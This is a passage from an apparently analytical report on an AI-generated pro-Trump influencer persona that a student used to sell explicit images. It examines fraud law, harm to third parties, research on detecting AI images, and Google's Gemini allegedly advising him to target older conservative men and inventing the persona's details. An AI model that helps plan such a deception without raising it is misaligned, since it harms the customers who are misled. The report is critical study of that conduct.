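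Whether Emily's existence was material depends on what buyers wanted, and the evidence on that is disputed. The constant questions about whether she was real suggest that it mattered to them, but it may not have mattered to those who kept paying after the disclosure. Other customers of adult sites have cared whom they were talking to. In 2024, subscribers in California sued the owner of OnlyFans and several management agencies, alleging that they had paid to talk to creators but had reached hired stand-ins.

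Sam's late disclosure would be of limited help to him. American courts have long held that a seller can break this law by using deception to make first contact, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. In *Resort Car Rental System v. FTC* (1975), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a company that advertised cars under the name "Dollar-A-Day" but charged more, even though customers could find out the real price before they signed. Sam's position is weaker because, by his own account, he told people after they had paid.

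The FTC has also pursued a business that resembled his. In 2014 it settled with JDI Dating, a British company whose websites sent new members messages from fake profiles. Members had to buy a subscription to reply. The company marked the profiles with a small symbol and explained the symbol elsewhere on the site, but the FTC considered this disclosure inadequate. JDI agreed to pay $616,165. Unlike Emily's customers, its members were trying to meet people nearby, so whether the women existed was plainly material.

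If Sam's account is accurate, the FTC would have a good argument that he broke the law when he took first payments on Fanvue, but it would have little reason to bring the case. The agency can act against foreign sellers who harm American consumers, but it would have to identify and pursue a student abroad over a few thousand dollars.

### Criminal fraud in the United States and India

To prove wire fraud, a federal crime in the United States, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to defraud and used electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through material lies. Sam's argument that buyers received their pictures became less useful in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Kousisis v. United States*.

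Stamatios Kousisis worked for a painting company that won public contracts in Philadelphia. The contracts required the company to use a disadvantaged business, and it promised to buy paint supplies from one, but that business only passed paperwork along. The company did the painting, and Kousisis argued that he could not be guilty because the state had got the work it paid for. The court disagreed, holding that someone who uses a material lie to draw another person into a transaction can commit wire fraud even if he does not mean to cause a financial loss.

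So showing that the pictures were worth their price would not be enough to clear Sam. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the lie was material and that he intended to use it to get money. *Kousisis* did not settle exactly how important a lie must be to count as material.

An earlier case, *United States v. Takhalov* (2016), involved similar bait. Bar owners in Miami Beach had hired women to pose as tourists and bring men in to buy drinks. A federal appeals court overturned wire fraud convictions because the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that hiding the women's jobs was not enough by itself to prove fraud. The court distinguished a lie that merely brings in a customer from one about the price or quality of what he buys. *Kousisis* weakened the part of this reasoning that required an intent to harm, but courts may still use the distinction to judge which lies are material.

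Sam would have a harder time relying on that distinction than the bar owners did. The men in Miami Beach got real vodka. Emily brought in customers, but she was also part of what they paid for, as the subject of the pictures and the supposed author of the messages. Someone who buys a baseball with a forged autograph gets a ball, but not what he paid for. A subscriber who believed Emily was a real woman could make the same complaint about her nude pictures.

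The prosecution would find intent harder to prove. The remark that Trump supporters "fall for it" would help its case. Messages in which Sam volunteered that Emily was artificial would be good evidence for the defence, because people planning to cheat their customers do not usually warn them before they spend more. A conviction looks much less likely than a finding of deception under consumer law, unless the messages show that he rarely gave the warning.

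The facts closely fit the Indian offence of cheating by personation, which means cheating someone by pretending to be another person. Section 319 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that took effect in July 2024, applies whether that other person is real or imaginary, so it is no defence that Emily never existed. The maximum sentence is five years. Under a separate section of the Information Technology Act, cheating by personation through a computer carries a sentence of up to three years.

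Both laws require prosecutors to prove cheating, not just impersonation. Cheating generally means deceiving a person and dishonestly inducing him to hand over property, so the case would depend on what each buyer believed when he paid. A subscriber who believed Emily was real until Sam told him otherwise would be a stronger witness than one who had already guessed the truth.

No complaint, criminal charge, lawsuit or refund claim over Emily Hart has come to light, but this is only weak evidence that customers were satisfied. A man who has sent explicit videos of himself to an invented woman has good reason to keep quiet. He also doesn't know Sam's name, and may not think $20 is worth reporting to the police. Some customers could have disputed the charge with their card company, which would leave no public record.

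Instagram banned the account for "fraudulent" activity, but that doesn't prove anyone lost money. A platform can call an account fraudulent under its own rules just because it misrepresents who runs it.

### People who never bought anything

Sydney Sweeney may also have a complaint if Sam built Emily's face from a picture of Sweeney. American states generally let people control the commercial use of their identity. California, for instance, forbids knowingly using someone's photograph or likeness without permission to sell goods. Sam's use was clearly commercial, since he used the face to sell pictures and clothing.

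It is less clear that the face was still Sweeney's. A court would ask whether people could recognise her, but Emily reminded Dickson of Jennifer Lawrence. If a generator blends an actress's features into a face that nobody connects with her, she may have no claim over the result, even though she never agreed to the use of her features.

A recognisable likeness to Sweeney would have been much more serious in the explicit pictures. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish an AI-made intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real one. The Act would cover Emily's pictures only if viewers took them for Sweeney herself, and nobody has reported that they did.

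Adult creators face a more direct threat from accounts that copy them. IBTimes UK's *AI Clones of OnlyFans Stars Are Tricking Fans Into Paying* (2026) reports creators' warnings that fake accounts are imitating their faces and voices and taking fans' money. Those fans believe they are paying a particular woman, who loses the income and control over how she appears. Emily did not replace anyone in this way, but her creator competed with real women for the same men's money, at far lower cost and without having to appear naked.

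Real conservative creators exist. Dickson named Brandi Love, an adult performer who openly supports Trump but seldom makes politics part of her performance. Emily fully combined politics with adult content and agreed with her customers about everything, which a person would find hard to keep up. KQED's host pointed out that creators often work for years to earn what she said Sam earned in days. Nobody has measured whether Emily took customers from them. One account that lasted less than two months can't have taken many, but a large number of such accounts might.

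Emily Austin, a conservative podcast host, told Fox News that she was working too hard and joked that she should have "just AI'd" herself. She called for more openness about who is real but did not expect AI to replace her. Creative Bloq's *Could the Emily Hart AI hoax change the internet forever?* sees a greater danger for lesser-known creators. If followers become suspicious, they may trust only people who are already famous or have a recognised life offline, and newcomers would have to prove they exist. It also raises the question of whether followers will care.

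*Synthetic Influence and Real Profits* (Vissamsetti, 2026), a post for the cybersecurity organisation CyberPeace, likewise argues that the case is more than online fraud, because it raises the question of what influence means if users can't tell real people from invented ones. Such a loss of trust would harm honest creators and their audiences even if all of Sam's subscribers had been content. The loss of trust is so far a prediction, and one small account is unlikely to cause it alone.

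The immigrants, transgender people and others whom Emily's posts attacked had no part in the bargain. The Independent quoted one post suggesting that Democrats wanted illegal immigrants only for their votes. The attacks may be worse because Sam did not believe what he posted and so could not defend it as sincere.

The Daily Wire reports that he predicted an AI-generated "hot girl Nazi influencer" would "break all the records", though he did not say that he had made one. The captions he published named no individual, so nobody could easily sue over them, and American law protects most political abuse of this kind. An immigrant or transgender person who saw one of Emily's posts had no way to know that a student in India had written it for money.

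Indians then faced hostility because of the exposure. ThePrint found people on X repeating the stereotype that Indians are habitual scammers. One user mocked people who call Indians unintelligent one day and complain the next that Indians have outwitted them. On Fox News, Austin suggested that "we can crack down on" Pakistani and Indian men who pretend to be attractive women online, although the case involved one Indian and no Pakistanis. The Daily Wire put Sam's nationality next to the word "scammer" in its headline.

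Sam is not responsible for other people's racism, and he encountered some of it himself while posing as Emily. But he had spent weeks encouraging hostility toward immigrants while hoping to become one, and strangers then directed similar hostility at people whose only connection to him was their nationality.

### The records that would settle it

Neither Sam nor anyone who reported on the case has described the text of Emily's Fanvue profile. That text, with the dates of any changes, would show whether subscribers could have learned that she was artificial before they paid. A clear notice at the top of the page from the first day would answer much of the accusation about Fanvue, though not about Instagram. A notice that Sam added after weeks of sales would suggest that he had changed his mind.

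The message logs matter even more. They would show when Sam told each subscriber that Emily wasn't real, whether he did so every time, and which replies came from Fanvue's software. Together with the payment records, they would show how much money arrived before the disclosure and how many subscribers left after it. If most left at once, whether Emily existed was material to them, whatever the two or three admirers said. Sam's defence would be much stronger if nearly all stayed and went on tipping.

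Fanvue may still have these records, and Sam may have copies, since he kept his conversation with Gemini and gave it to WIRED. A single subscriber could also supply part of the answer by showing from his inbox when he first paid and when Emily told him she was AI-generated.

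## Whether conservatives were easier to fool

Sam believed conservatives were easier to fool. He called Trump supporters "super dumb" in his WIRED interview, and he told KQED that liberals are usually smart and have "basic common sense". He already held this opinion before he created Emily, when he and his friends used to joke about how stupid Trump supporters were. Dickson thinks Emily's audience probably knows less about technology than progressives do and is more gullible as a result, though she added that some liberals are easy to dupe too.

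Sam's evidence is that he also made a liberal version of Emily, which failed. According to ThePrint, he told WIRED that Democrats respond less because they recognise such pictures as "AI slop". (AI slop is slang for low-quality material made with AI.)

### The liberal account

Sam started the second account when Emily's was already doing well. The new account posted selfies of a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring, holding a coffee cup in Bushwick, a fashionable part of Brooklyn. Sam says people called her slop and trash, while the men on Emily's page asked whether Emily was single.

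The two accounts differed in much more than politics. Dickson described the red-haired woman as generic and less fully developed than Emily, who had a home town, a job, a favourite beer and a long list of enemies. Sam had modelled Emily on an already successful pro-Trump account, and he has not mentioned basing the other woman on a liberal one. He was also busy running Emily at the time.

Sam may have given up on the liberal account too early. The part of WIRED's article reposted on Campfyre, a web forum, calls it "short-lived". Emily needed three weeks to reach 1,000 followers, then gained about 13,000 more in the fourth. If Sam had closed her account after three weeks, she would have looked like a failure too. He has not said how long the liberal account ran or how many followers it had.

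Three of Sam's four attempts at a persona failed, including his earlier Indian influencer and generic pretty women. He did not take the Indian influencer's failure as evidence that Indian men were hard to fool. With so many failures, no single one needs a special explanation.

Luck also matters a great deal when people can see what others like. In an experiment published in 2006 by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, about 14,000 people could download 48 songs by unknown bands. Many of the participants were split into eight groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. One song finished first in one group and 40th in another. Instagram promotes posts that get a good early response, so two equally good accounts can end up with very different followings.

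The platform itself may also favor one side's content. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, researchers who ran automated test accounts on TikTok during the 2024 election found that it disproportionately recommended anti-Democratic videos. That was a different platform, but the finding shows that an account's reach depends on more than how gullible its audience is.

Sam's story also suggests that Emily fooled some liberals. His rage bait relied on them to argue with her, and people who angrily tell her she is wrong about abortion probably think she is real, even if they never send her a tip.

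### One Trump voter in 5,000

About 77 million Americans voted for Trump in 2024. Even if all of Emily's 15,000 followers had been among them, they would have made up only a tiny share:

15,000 ÷ 77,000,000 ≈ 0.02%, or about one Trump voter in 5,000

The real share must have been smaller, because Sam also heard from men in Germany and Switzerland, and some followers may have been liberals who came to argue. Not every follower believed she was real, either.

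Most Trump voters never saw Emily, so they had no chance to be fooled, and few of the people who did see her followed her. If Sam's figure of 20 million views is right, she gained about one follower for every 1,300 views. If he exaggerated the views tenfold, she gained about one for every 130.

Sam was judging tens of millions of conservatives by an even narrower group, the few hundred men who wrote to him each day. They had lingered over pictures of a young woman in a bikini, and some had paid for explicit ones. Some were in their sixties or seventies, and some were lonely or unhappily married. Conservatives who recognised the pictures as AI-generated could scroll past, and Sam would never have heard from them.

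### How well people spot AI-generated pictures

Sam's claim that liberals recognise AI pictures assumes that recognising them is fairly easy. *Is this real?* summarises older studies of still faces, in which people either did no better than chance or got 60 to 65% right. Recent results vary even more, mainly because researchers choose such different pictures.

Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult images for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and the 165 participants were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found an average accuracy of 85.2% among 1,664 adults who judged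 portraits made with tools from July 2025.

Emily was probably neither the easiest nor the hardest case, since her out-of-place sunglasses also hid some of the software's mistakes.

A test using an image generator closely related to Sam's gives little support to the idea that liberals would have seen through her. The Yale Youth Poll showed voters two real headshots and two made with Google's Nano Banana 2. Most people were confident that they could spot AI images, but Dozier (2026) reported in *Gen Z’s Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You’d Expect* that 80% of those aged 18 to 34 recognised them only half the time, no better than guessing.

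This age group leans left. In Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), which covers the same March survey of 3,429 registered voters, between 52% and 62% of young voters planned to vote for Democrats, depending on age. The test included only two AI pictures, and Dozier does not split the results by party. Still, if Democrats in general could easily recognise AI pictures, young voters should have done better.

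People on the left have also believed AI images, or been unsure whether they were real, when the subject suited them. In December 2025 the Democratic strategist Keith Edwards posted an AI-generated picture of Trump leaning on a walker. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, thought it might be satire, but Atlanta Black Star (2025) found viewers asking whether it was real. A month later, fake videos of people confronting immigration officers drew views from opponents of those officers. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told the Associated Press that some of these viewers may have been indulging in "wishful thinking" (Huamani, 2026, *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*). He also believes that most viewers can't tell whether such videos are fake. Like Sam's liberal account, these examples are anecdotal evidence.

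Even if Emily's followers were bad at spotting AI, "dumb" may be the wrong word for them. The psychologist Isabel Gauthier and two colleagues found that people who are good at telling similar-looking objects apart are also better at spotting AI-generated faces, according to Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* (2026). SciTechDaily reports that neither intelligence nor familiarity with AI predicted who did well.

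### Age

Sam's claim has better support if it is really about older people. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of Kim and Kim's experiment by age. Each participant judged 20 portraits, half of them real.

| Age | Correct answers | Average mistakes in 20 portraits |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 88.5% | 2.3 |
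| 30s | 87.7% | 2.5 |
| 40s | 80.5% | 3.9 |
| 50s | 71.8% | 5.6 |
| 60s | 65.9% | 6.8 |

People in their sixties made about three times as many mistakes as people in their twenties. Age alone could explain what Sam saw. If Emily attracted men in their sixties and the woman in Bushwick attracted people in their twenties, the conservative audience would have been much worse at spotting AI even if party made no difference.

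Phones, which most people use to look at Instagram, seem to make the decline in accuracy with age worse. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points for each year of age among people who took the test on a phone, but by only 0.23 points among those who used a computer. Across a 40-year age gap, that adds up to about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer.

These figures probably overstate the decline for men like Emily's followers. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men, so the male average fell less steeply. The participants were also volunteers who had found the test online, in Korean or English, and few of the older ones used a computer. But older adults also did worse than younger ones in another experiment, *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, in which 1,800 people judged political images that had circulated on social media.

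Kim and colleagues found that as accuracy in the portrait test fell with age, people took more AI faces for real and more real faces for AI. They found almost no bias towards answering "real" or "AI" in any age group, so older people were not simply more trusting. An older man who believed Emily was real might therefore also have doubted a photo of a real nurse.

Older people can be good at judging other kinds of false content. A study summarised by PsyPost found that older Americans were often better than younger ones at telling true headlines from false ones, but engaged more with dubious news because they were more partisan. *The age of misinformation* (Ramos and Van Boven, 2026) also found greater partisan bias among older people when they judged and shared information. An older Trump supporter may therefore have accepted Emily both because he was less likely to notice a fault in the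 picture and because he was more inclined to like someone who agreed with him.

### Party

Sam's best support comes from research on what people share. In X's Community Notes system, users write corrections to misleading posts, and a correction appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that this system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans were not noticeably overrepresented on X, so their numbers don't explain the gap. Bias among professional fact-checkers doesn't explain it either, because users made the judgements.

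Other studies have had similar results. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that conservative users shared lower-quality news than liberal users on each of seven platforms. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) reported that during the election, AI detection software flagged 9.2% of the images that right-leaning accounts shared and 3.9% of those that left-leaning accounts shared. However, most of the flagged images were harmless or unrelated to politics, and people who share an AI image may know that it is AI-generated.

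There is less evidence about what people believe, and it is more mixed. In a study that PsyPost (2023) described, conservatives were worse than liberals at telling true news from false, but ideology influenced liberals' judgement more. The American experiment in *The Misleading count* tested warnings on social media posts. Republicans were slightly less willing than Democrats to share the posts they saw (an effect size of 0.21, which researchers usually call small), and Democrats responded a little more to the warnings.

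Another survey may help explain the liberal persona's hostile reception. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* asked 3,057 Americans whom they would block, mute or unfollow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would do this to someone who shared false content. If the same holds for AI pictures, a fake liberal woman would lose more of her potential audience than a fake conservative one, even if both sides were equally good at spotting fakes.

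Together, these studies make it likely that American conservatives share more false or poor-quality political content than liberals do, which supports Sam's view. But recognising a false news story and recognising an AI-generated face take different abilities, and the research on faces offers much more evidence about age than about party. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, people often dismissed real photographs as AI when the photographs conflicted with their politics. Participants recognised 82% of the AI images but only 64% of the real ones, so they mistook real images for AI more often than the reverse.

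The only direct comparison of the parties on fake images is an opinion poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Republicans less confident than Democrats in spotting AI deepfakes* (2024). In it, 45% of Republican voters and 35% of Democratic voters had little or no confidence that they could spot a fake, but nobody tested whether they were right. The young voters in the Yale poll were confident and did badly, so the Democrats' greater confidence is weak evidence that they are better at spotting fakes.

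### Other reasons Emily did better

Even a large difference in sales between the two personas would not show which audience was easier to deceive, because people had other reasons to prefer Emily.

Sam thinks Americans paid because they are used to tipping. That helps explain why Emily earned more than his Indian influencer, but not why she did better than the woman in Bushwick, since American liberals tip too. Her customers' age might explain that difference. According to the advice Sam got from Gemini, older conservative men often have more disposable income and are more loyal.

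Emily's politics were also easy to recognise from her red cap and flag bikini, whereas red hair and a cup of coffee could belong to anyone. Dickson thinks Trump's online supporters have a much stronger visual style than progressives do. An X user quoted by ThePrint joked that a communist, transgender anime character would have fooled liberals better. The user had a fair point, since Sam may not have understood what liberals wanted to see.

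Emily may also have stood out because young women who love Trump are unusual. Most American women under 30 are liberal. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told WIRED that young women who support Trump are "more attention-grabbing".

Dickson's main explanation is that men paid to have their opinions confirmed. Emily was beautiful and agreed with them about everything, and Dickson suspects they found the agreement even more exciting than the pictures. She thinks this appeals especially to Trump supporters, but she doesn't compare them with liberals. People who watched fake confrontations with immigration officers may also have enjoyed having their opinions confirmed.

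Some of Emily's fans knew that she was artificial and did not mind. Trump's supporters had already seen plenty of AI images that nobody expected them to believe. Alex Mahadevan, a media literacy specialist, told the German broadcaster DW that such images are "not designed to deceive the viewer" but to push a political message. A conservative who treats Emily as a kind of cartoon may tolerate AI pictures more than a liberal does, without being any worse at recognising them. But The Philadelphia Inquirer found thousands of commenters on similar accounts who seemed to think the women were real.

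Emily's style and rarity probably explain much of her larger following, and her customers' age and money probably explain much of her income. The evidence is thin, but neither explanation depends on conservatives being stupid.

### The teenagers of Veles

Other young people far from America had already noticed that they could make money from Trump supporters. In November 2016, Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News reported that people in Veles, a town of about 45,000 in what is now North Macedonia, were running at least 140 websites about American politics. Many of the owners were teenagers. They posted sensational and often false stories on Facebook and earned advertising money when Americans clicked through.

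Like Sam, they said they cared about the money, not Trump. Some had tried left-wing stories or stories supporting Bernie Sanders, who ran for the Democratic nomination that year, but told BuzzFeed News that nothing did as well on Facebook as pro-Trump material.

Their experience makes Sam's more believable, because he ran only one account on each side, whereas many people in Veles tried to make money from American politics and settled on the same audience. But they didn't choose that audience independently. In a small town, a teenager who hears that a neighbour is getting rich from Trump stories will copy the neighbour. People in Veles also took much of their material from right-wing American websites, so they had a ready supply for one side.

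In 2017, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow published figures that show how much the supply of false stories can matter. They collected 115 false stories that favoured Trump and 41 that favoured his opponent, Hillary Clinton. Facebook users had shared the Trump stories about 30 million times and the Clinton stories 7.6 million times, a ratio of almost four to one. But the average Trump story had about 261,000 shares and the average Clinton story about 185,000, a ratio of only 1.4 to one, so most of the gap came from the larger number of Trump stories.

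People may have written more pro-Trump stories because those stories sold. But anyone who looked only at the totals would still have greatly overestimated how much better a single pro-Trump story did. Sam could have made a similar mistake, because he put far more work into Emily than into her liberal counterpart.

### A fair test

A fair test would need many accounts on each side, with the same amount of work put into each. Researchers could invent a set of women and create two versions of each, with the same face, job, poses and number of posts but different politics. Conservatives would write the conservative captions and liberals the liberal ones, and a separate panel from each side would check that the two versions appealed equally to their intended audiences. The researchers would randomize when each version posted and which song went with each Reel. Every account would run for the same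 time, preferably several months, because Emily's account started slowly.

The number of accounts depends on how much luck affects their success. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is:

accounts on each side ≈ 16 × (spread due to luck ÷ difference to detect)²

Followings vary so widely that they are best compared in powers of ten, where a tenfold difference counts as 1 and a twofold difference as 0.3. Suppose luck typically moves an account's following up or down by a factor of ten. Detecting a twofold advantage for conservative accounts would then take 16 × (1 ÷ 0.3)², or about 180 accounts on each side. Even a tenfold advantage would take 16 accounts on each side, and Sam had only one.

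*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes an experiment in which Republican and Democratic bots reposted political material and then followed real users. The paper acknowledges that the Republican bots may have shared lower-quality information, so users might have been reacting to the content as well as to the party, a problem that would arise here too.

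Counting followers would still not show who had been fooled. The researchers would have to ask Democrats and Republicans of the same age and sex whether they thought the woman was real, and compare their answers. They could do this without deceiving the public by recruiting volunteers, showing them real and invented profiles in a simulated feed, and telling them afterwards which were which. The results would support Sam's claim if conservatives mistook more of the invented women for real people than liberals of the same age did, without also doubting more of the real ones.

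## What Gemini advised, and whether Google bears responsibility

Gemini, Google's chatbot, encouraged Sam to target conservative men with Emily Hart. How much blame Google deserves depends on what he had told Gemini, and only a few sentences of the conversation are public.

### The conversation

WIRED worked from a transcript that Sam supplied. According to accounts published in April, he asked Gemini for help because his pictures of generic attractive women were not succeeding. Gemini advised him that with a generic "hot girl" he would be "competing with a million other models". It recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche" as a "cheat code", on the grounds that conservatives, especially older American men, were an audience that "often has higher disposable income and is more loyal".

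The Independent, BroBible and Moneywise all summarised the same WIRED article, but they disagree about who first mentioned conservatives. The Independent and BroBible say Sam gave Gemini some options for making the woman more appealing, and the chatbot chose from them. Moneywise says Gemini came up with the options itself. If Sam wrote the list, he had already thought of conservatives and Gemini only ranked his ideas. That version is slightly more likely, since Moneywise also got the account's launch date wrong by most of a year.

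The published parts of the transcript don't describe conservatives as gullible. Dickson thinks Emily's audience is, but she told KQED that Gemini "did not explicitly say this". The Daily Beast wrote that Gemini had advised Sam to try to "swindle" conservatives, but the verb seems to be the writer's own. On the podcast, Dickson also said that Gemini "apparently" called a MAGA woman in a bikini "gold", which sounds like a paraphrase.

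A Google spokesperson gave The Independent and The Daily Beast the same reply, saying that Google designed Gemini to answer requests "without conveying a particular set of beliefs" and to offer a range of viewpoints if someone asks for its opinion. The spokesperson added that in WIRED's examples someone had asked how to reach people with certain political views, and Gemini had "responded accordingly". WIRED got a shorter statement about neutral responses, which ThePrint quotes. The Daily Beast took Google's reply as disputing Sam's account, but Google did not deny in any of these statements that Gemini produced the quoted words.

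Google's first sentence answers a complaint about political bias. Google gave Fox News much the same wording when the author Wynton Hall accused Gemini of bias against conservatives. Hall had asked it which senators had broken Google's hate speech rules, and it named several Republicans and no Democrats. A promise of balance is a sensible reply to that. But the worry about Emily Hart is that Gemini helped someone mislead customers, which a politically neutral chatbot could also do.

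The second sentence is more relevant, but it doesn't quite match The Independent's account. A user who asks how to reach conservatives has already chosen that audience, whereas asking which of several audiences to pick leaves the choice to the chatbot. Sam may have asked both questions at different points, and Google was commenting only on the examples WIRED had sent it.

### Two accounts of where the idea came from

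According to WIRED, Gemini's advice saved a failing project. Sam's account to KQED in August starts earlier, with the AI-generated soldier who posed with Trump and the Indian influencer that failed. Gemini then came up with the nurse from Buffalo, but she was still fairly generic when he began posting. The first four or five private messages she received all came from older Trump supporters.

The dates allow for this. If the soldier was Jessica Foster, her account was new at the time. Moneywise, citing the Washington Post, reports that she gained a million followers in just over four months, which puts her start around mid-November 2025. Google released Nano Banana Pro, the image generator Sam used, on 20 November, and he opened Emily's account in January. He could have seen Foster, tried an Indian persona and posted some generic women, but all within about ten weeks, so the project that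 Gemini is supposed to have rescued was at most a couple of months old.

| | WIRED's version | KQED's version |
|---|---|---|
| What Sam had seen work | Not clear from the retellings | An AI-generated soldier with a large pro-Trump following |
| What failed first | Generic attractive women | An Indian influencer |
| What pointed to conservatives | Gemini's advice | The soldier, the first private messages and Gemini |
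| Without the advice | He might have given up or tried another niche | He would probably have reached the same audience |

The two versions overlap more than the table suggests. Sam told KQED he saw the soldier on Instagram, and ThePrint's summary of WIRED also says he got the idea while scrolling through Instagram. He may have mentioned her to WIRED in April, but the retellings left her out.

The order of events is harder to explain. If Gemini had already recommended conservatives as an audience, it is odd that Sam gave Emily a generic profile and waited for her first messages before making her political. Perhaps he had two conversations, one about her name and personality and another, after the messages arrived, about her audience. In that case, the warning about generic women may have referred to Emily herself. Or he may have misremembered, since he was describing January's events in August.

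Gemini's recommendation probably sped up a choice Sam was close to making anyway. He followed American politics, he already joked with his friends about Trump's supporters, and the soldier had shown him that the idea could work. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so if Sam's list made it obvious which option he liked, "cheat code" may have mostly reflected his own enthusiasm.

Google's products contributed more by helping to create Emily than by advising Sam. Gemini came up with her name, job and home town, and Google's image generator produced her pictures. Sam could have found his audience without any advice, but he needed software to make pictures of a woman who didn't exist. The OECD's summary of the incident leaves out the marketing advice and mentions Gemini only as the tool Sam used to create the persona.

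### Ordinary advice or help with a deception

The advice itself is common. Marketing courses teach that a newcomer in a crowded market should find a niche, preferably one whose customers have money and keep coming back. Companies already sell coffee, razors and mobile phone plans to American conservatives by appealing to shared politics. A consultant who recommended the same audience to a real model with a subscription page would have done nothing unusual.

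Inventing a woman is not necessarily deceptive. Companies have run openly computer-generated influencers for years, and Fanvue accepts AI-generated creators. A user who asks how to make such a character popular may intend to label her clearly as AI-generated. If Gemini refused every such request, it would refuse novelists, advertisers and game designers along with people like Sam. Refusing only when the audience is conservative would be worse, because conservatives could then rightly complain of political bias.

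But Sam's request may have given Gemini more reason for caution than an ordinary marketing question would. By WIRED's account, he came to it with a failing set of AI-generated pictures and wanted to make money. If he explained this, Gemini had nearly all the information needed to see the risk: the woman was invented, the income would come from lonely or curious men, and the plan would work best if they thought she was real. Swindlers, like ordinary businesses, look for loyal people with spare cash. A human consultant who heard all this and didn't ask whether the customers would be told she was invented could fairly be called careless.

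Most of the argument depends on that "if". The published excerpts don't include Sam's side of the conversation, so nobody outside WIRED and Google can tell whether he mentioned that the woman was artificial, that he meant to sell explicit pictures or that her profile would present her as a real nurse. The phrase "a million other models" could refer to human models or AI-generated ones, so it doesn't show whether he had mentioned that she was artificial.

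The excerpts may also leave out something in Gemini's favour. Chatbots often add cautions to their advice, and a sentence telling Sam to label the account as AI may have seemed too dull to quote. If Gemini included one, Sam ignored good advice and Google's position is much stronger. Otherwise, leaving it out is a fairer criticism of Gemini than the choice of niche, because Gemini could have answered the marketing question in full and added that followers should know Hart was AI-generated, without disadvantaging an honest user.

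### What the companies' rules covered

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified in December of that year, covers Gemini and Google's other AI tools and bans some of what Sam did. Sam made Emily's explicit pictures with Grok, so xAI's rules apply to those. xAI's acceptable use policy (2025), which took effect that January and probably still applied a year later, set fewer limits on sexual content than Google's and a broader duty to be open about AI.

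| | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No frauds, scams or "other deceptive actions" | No defrauding or scamming |
| Impersonation | No impersonating an individual, living or dead, in order to deceive | No violating a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity |
| Hiding the use of AI | No claiming that a human alone made the content, in order to deceive | No misleading people about the "nature and source" of images; users should disclose AI |
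| Sexual content | No sexually explicit content | No pornographic likenesses of real people; no general ban |

Google's ban on impersonation does not fit Emily well, because she did not represent a specific real person. It would matter only if people could recognise Sydney Sweeney in her face. The ban on deceptive actions fits much better. Sam presented an invented woman as real to men he hoped would pay, which was deceptive even if, as he claims, he told them afterwards.

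Emily claimed to be a registered nurse, and according to KQED the profile followed Gemini's suggestion. This raises another problem, because Google forbids misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health when they are made to deceive. There are no reports that she gave anyone medical advice, and the job seems to have been chosen to make her likeable. If Gemini did suggest the job, it was still a poor choice given Google's rule.

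These rules all apply to the user. Google's undated *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* separately lists what Gemini itself should not produce. It covers child safety, dangerous activities, gore, harmful factual errors, harassment and sexually explicit material, but has no heading for deception or fraud. The item on factual errors mentions people's finances, but it is about Gemini giving out false information, and the advice Sam got about his market may well have been true. The list is only a set of examples, and the guidelines remind users to follow the other policy. Still, every answer Sam received could have complied with the guidelines for Gemini even though he was planning to break the rules for users.

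That gap is the best reason to hold Google partly responsible. The company had decided that people should not use its AI to deceive others, so it could reasonably have trained Gemini to bring up deception when a user described a plan likely to involve it.

Google says it looks for this kind of misuse. Its help page on enforcement, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes using automated systems and human reviewers to find people who use generated content for "frauds, scams or other deceptive actions". Those it catches get a notice, and repeat offenders may lose access. No account of the case mentions a notice to Sam. In August he told KQED, "I am a Gemini guy", which suggests that Google had not locked him out. Google could see what he typed into Gemini and the pictures he made, but not what he told customers on Fanvue.

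xAI's rule about misleading people applies to Emily more directly, because it covers the source of images and doesn't depend on an intention to deceive. If Sam told subscribers that Emily was artificial only after they had paid, he was late in following it. The nudity itself was allowed. Musk has defended Grok by saying it was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

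xAI tightened its controls in the very month that Sam opened Emily's account, but the change would hardly have affected him. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported on 15 January that the company was responding to an outcry over pictures of women and children. The new block covered real people, and Emily wasn't one. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 images made by Grok's account on X around New Year showed people in minimal clothing. By the middle of January the share was below 10%. But Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Sam has not said which version he used.

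The rules on xAI's website, where the company now calls itself SpaceXSI, have since become more specific. A policy that took effect on 14 August 2026, two days after the first KQED episode, forbids misrepresenting identities and misleading others about AI by "creating fake accounts" (SpaceXSI, 2026). That closely describes Emily Hart, though nothing connects the change to her.

### Legal responsibility

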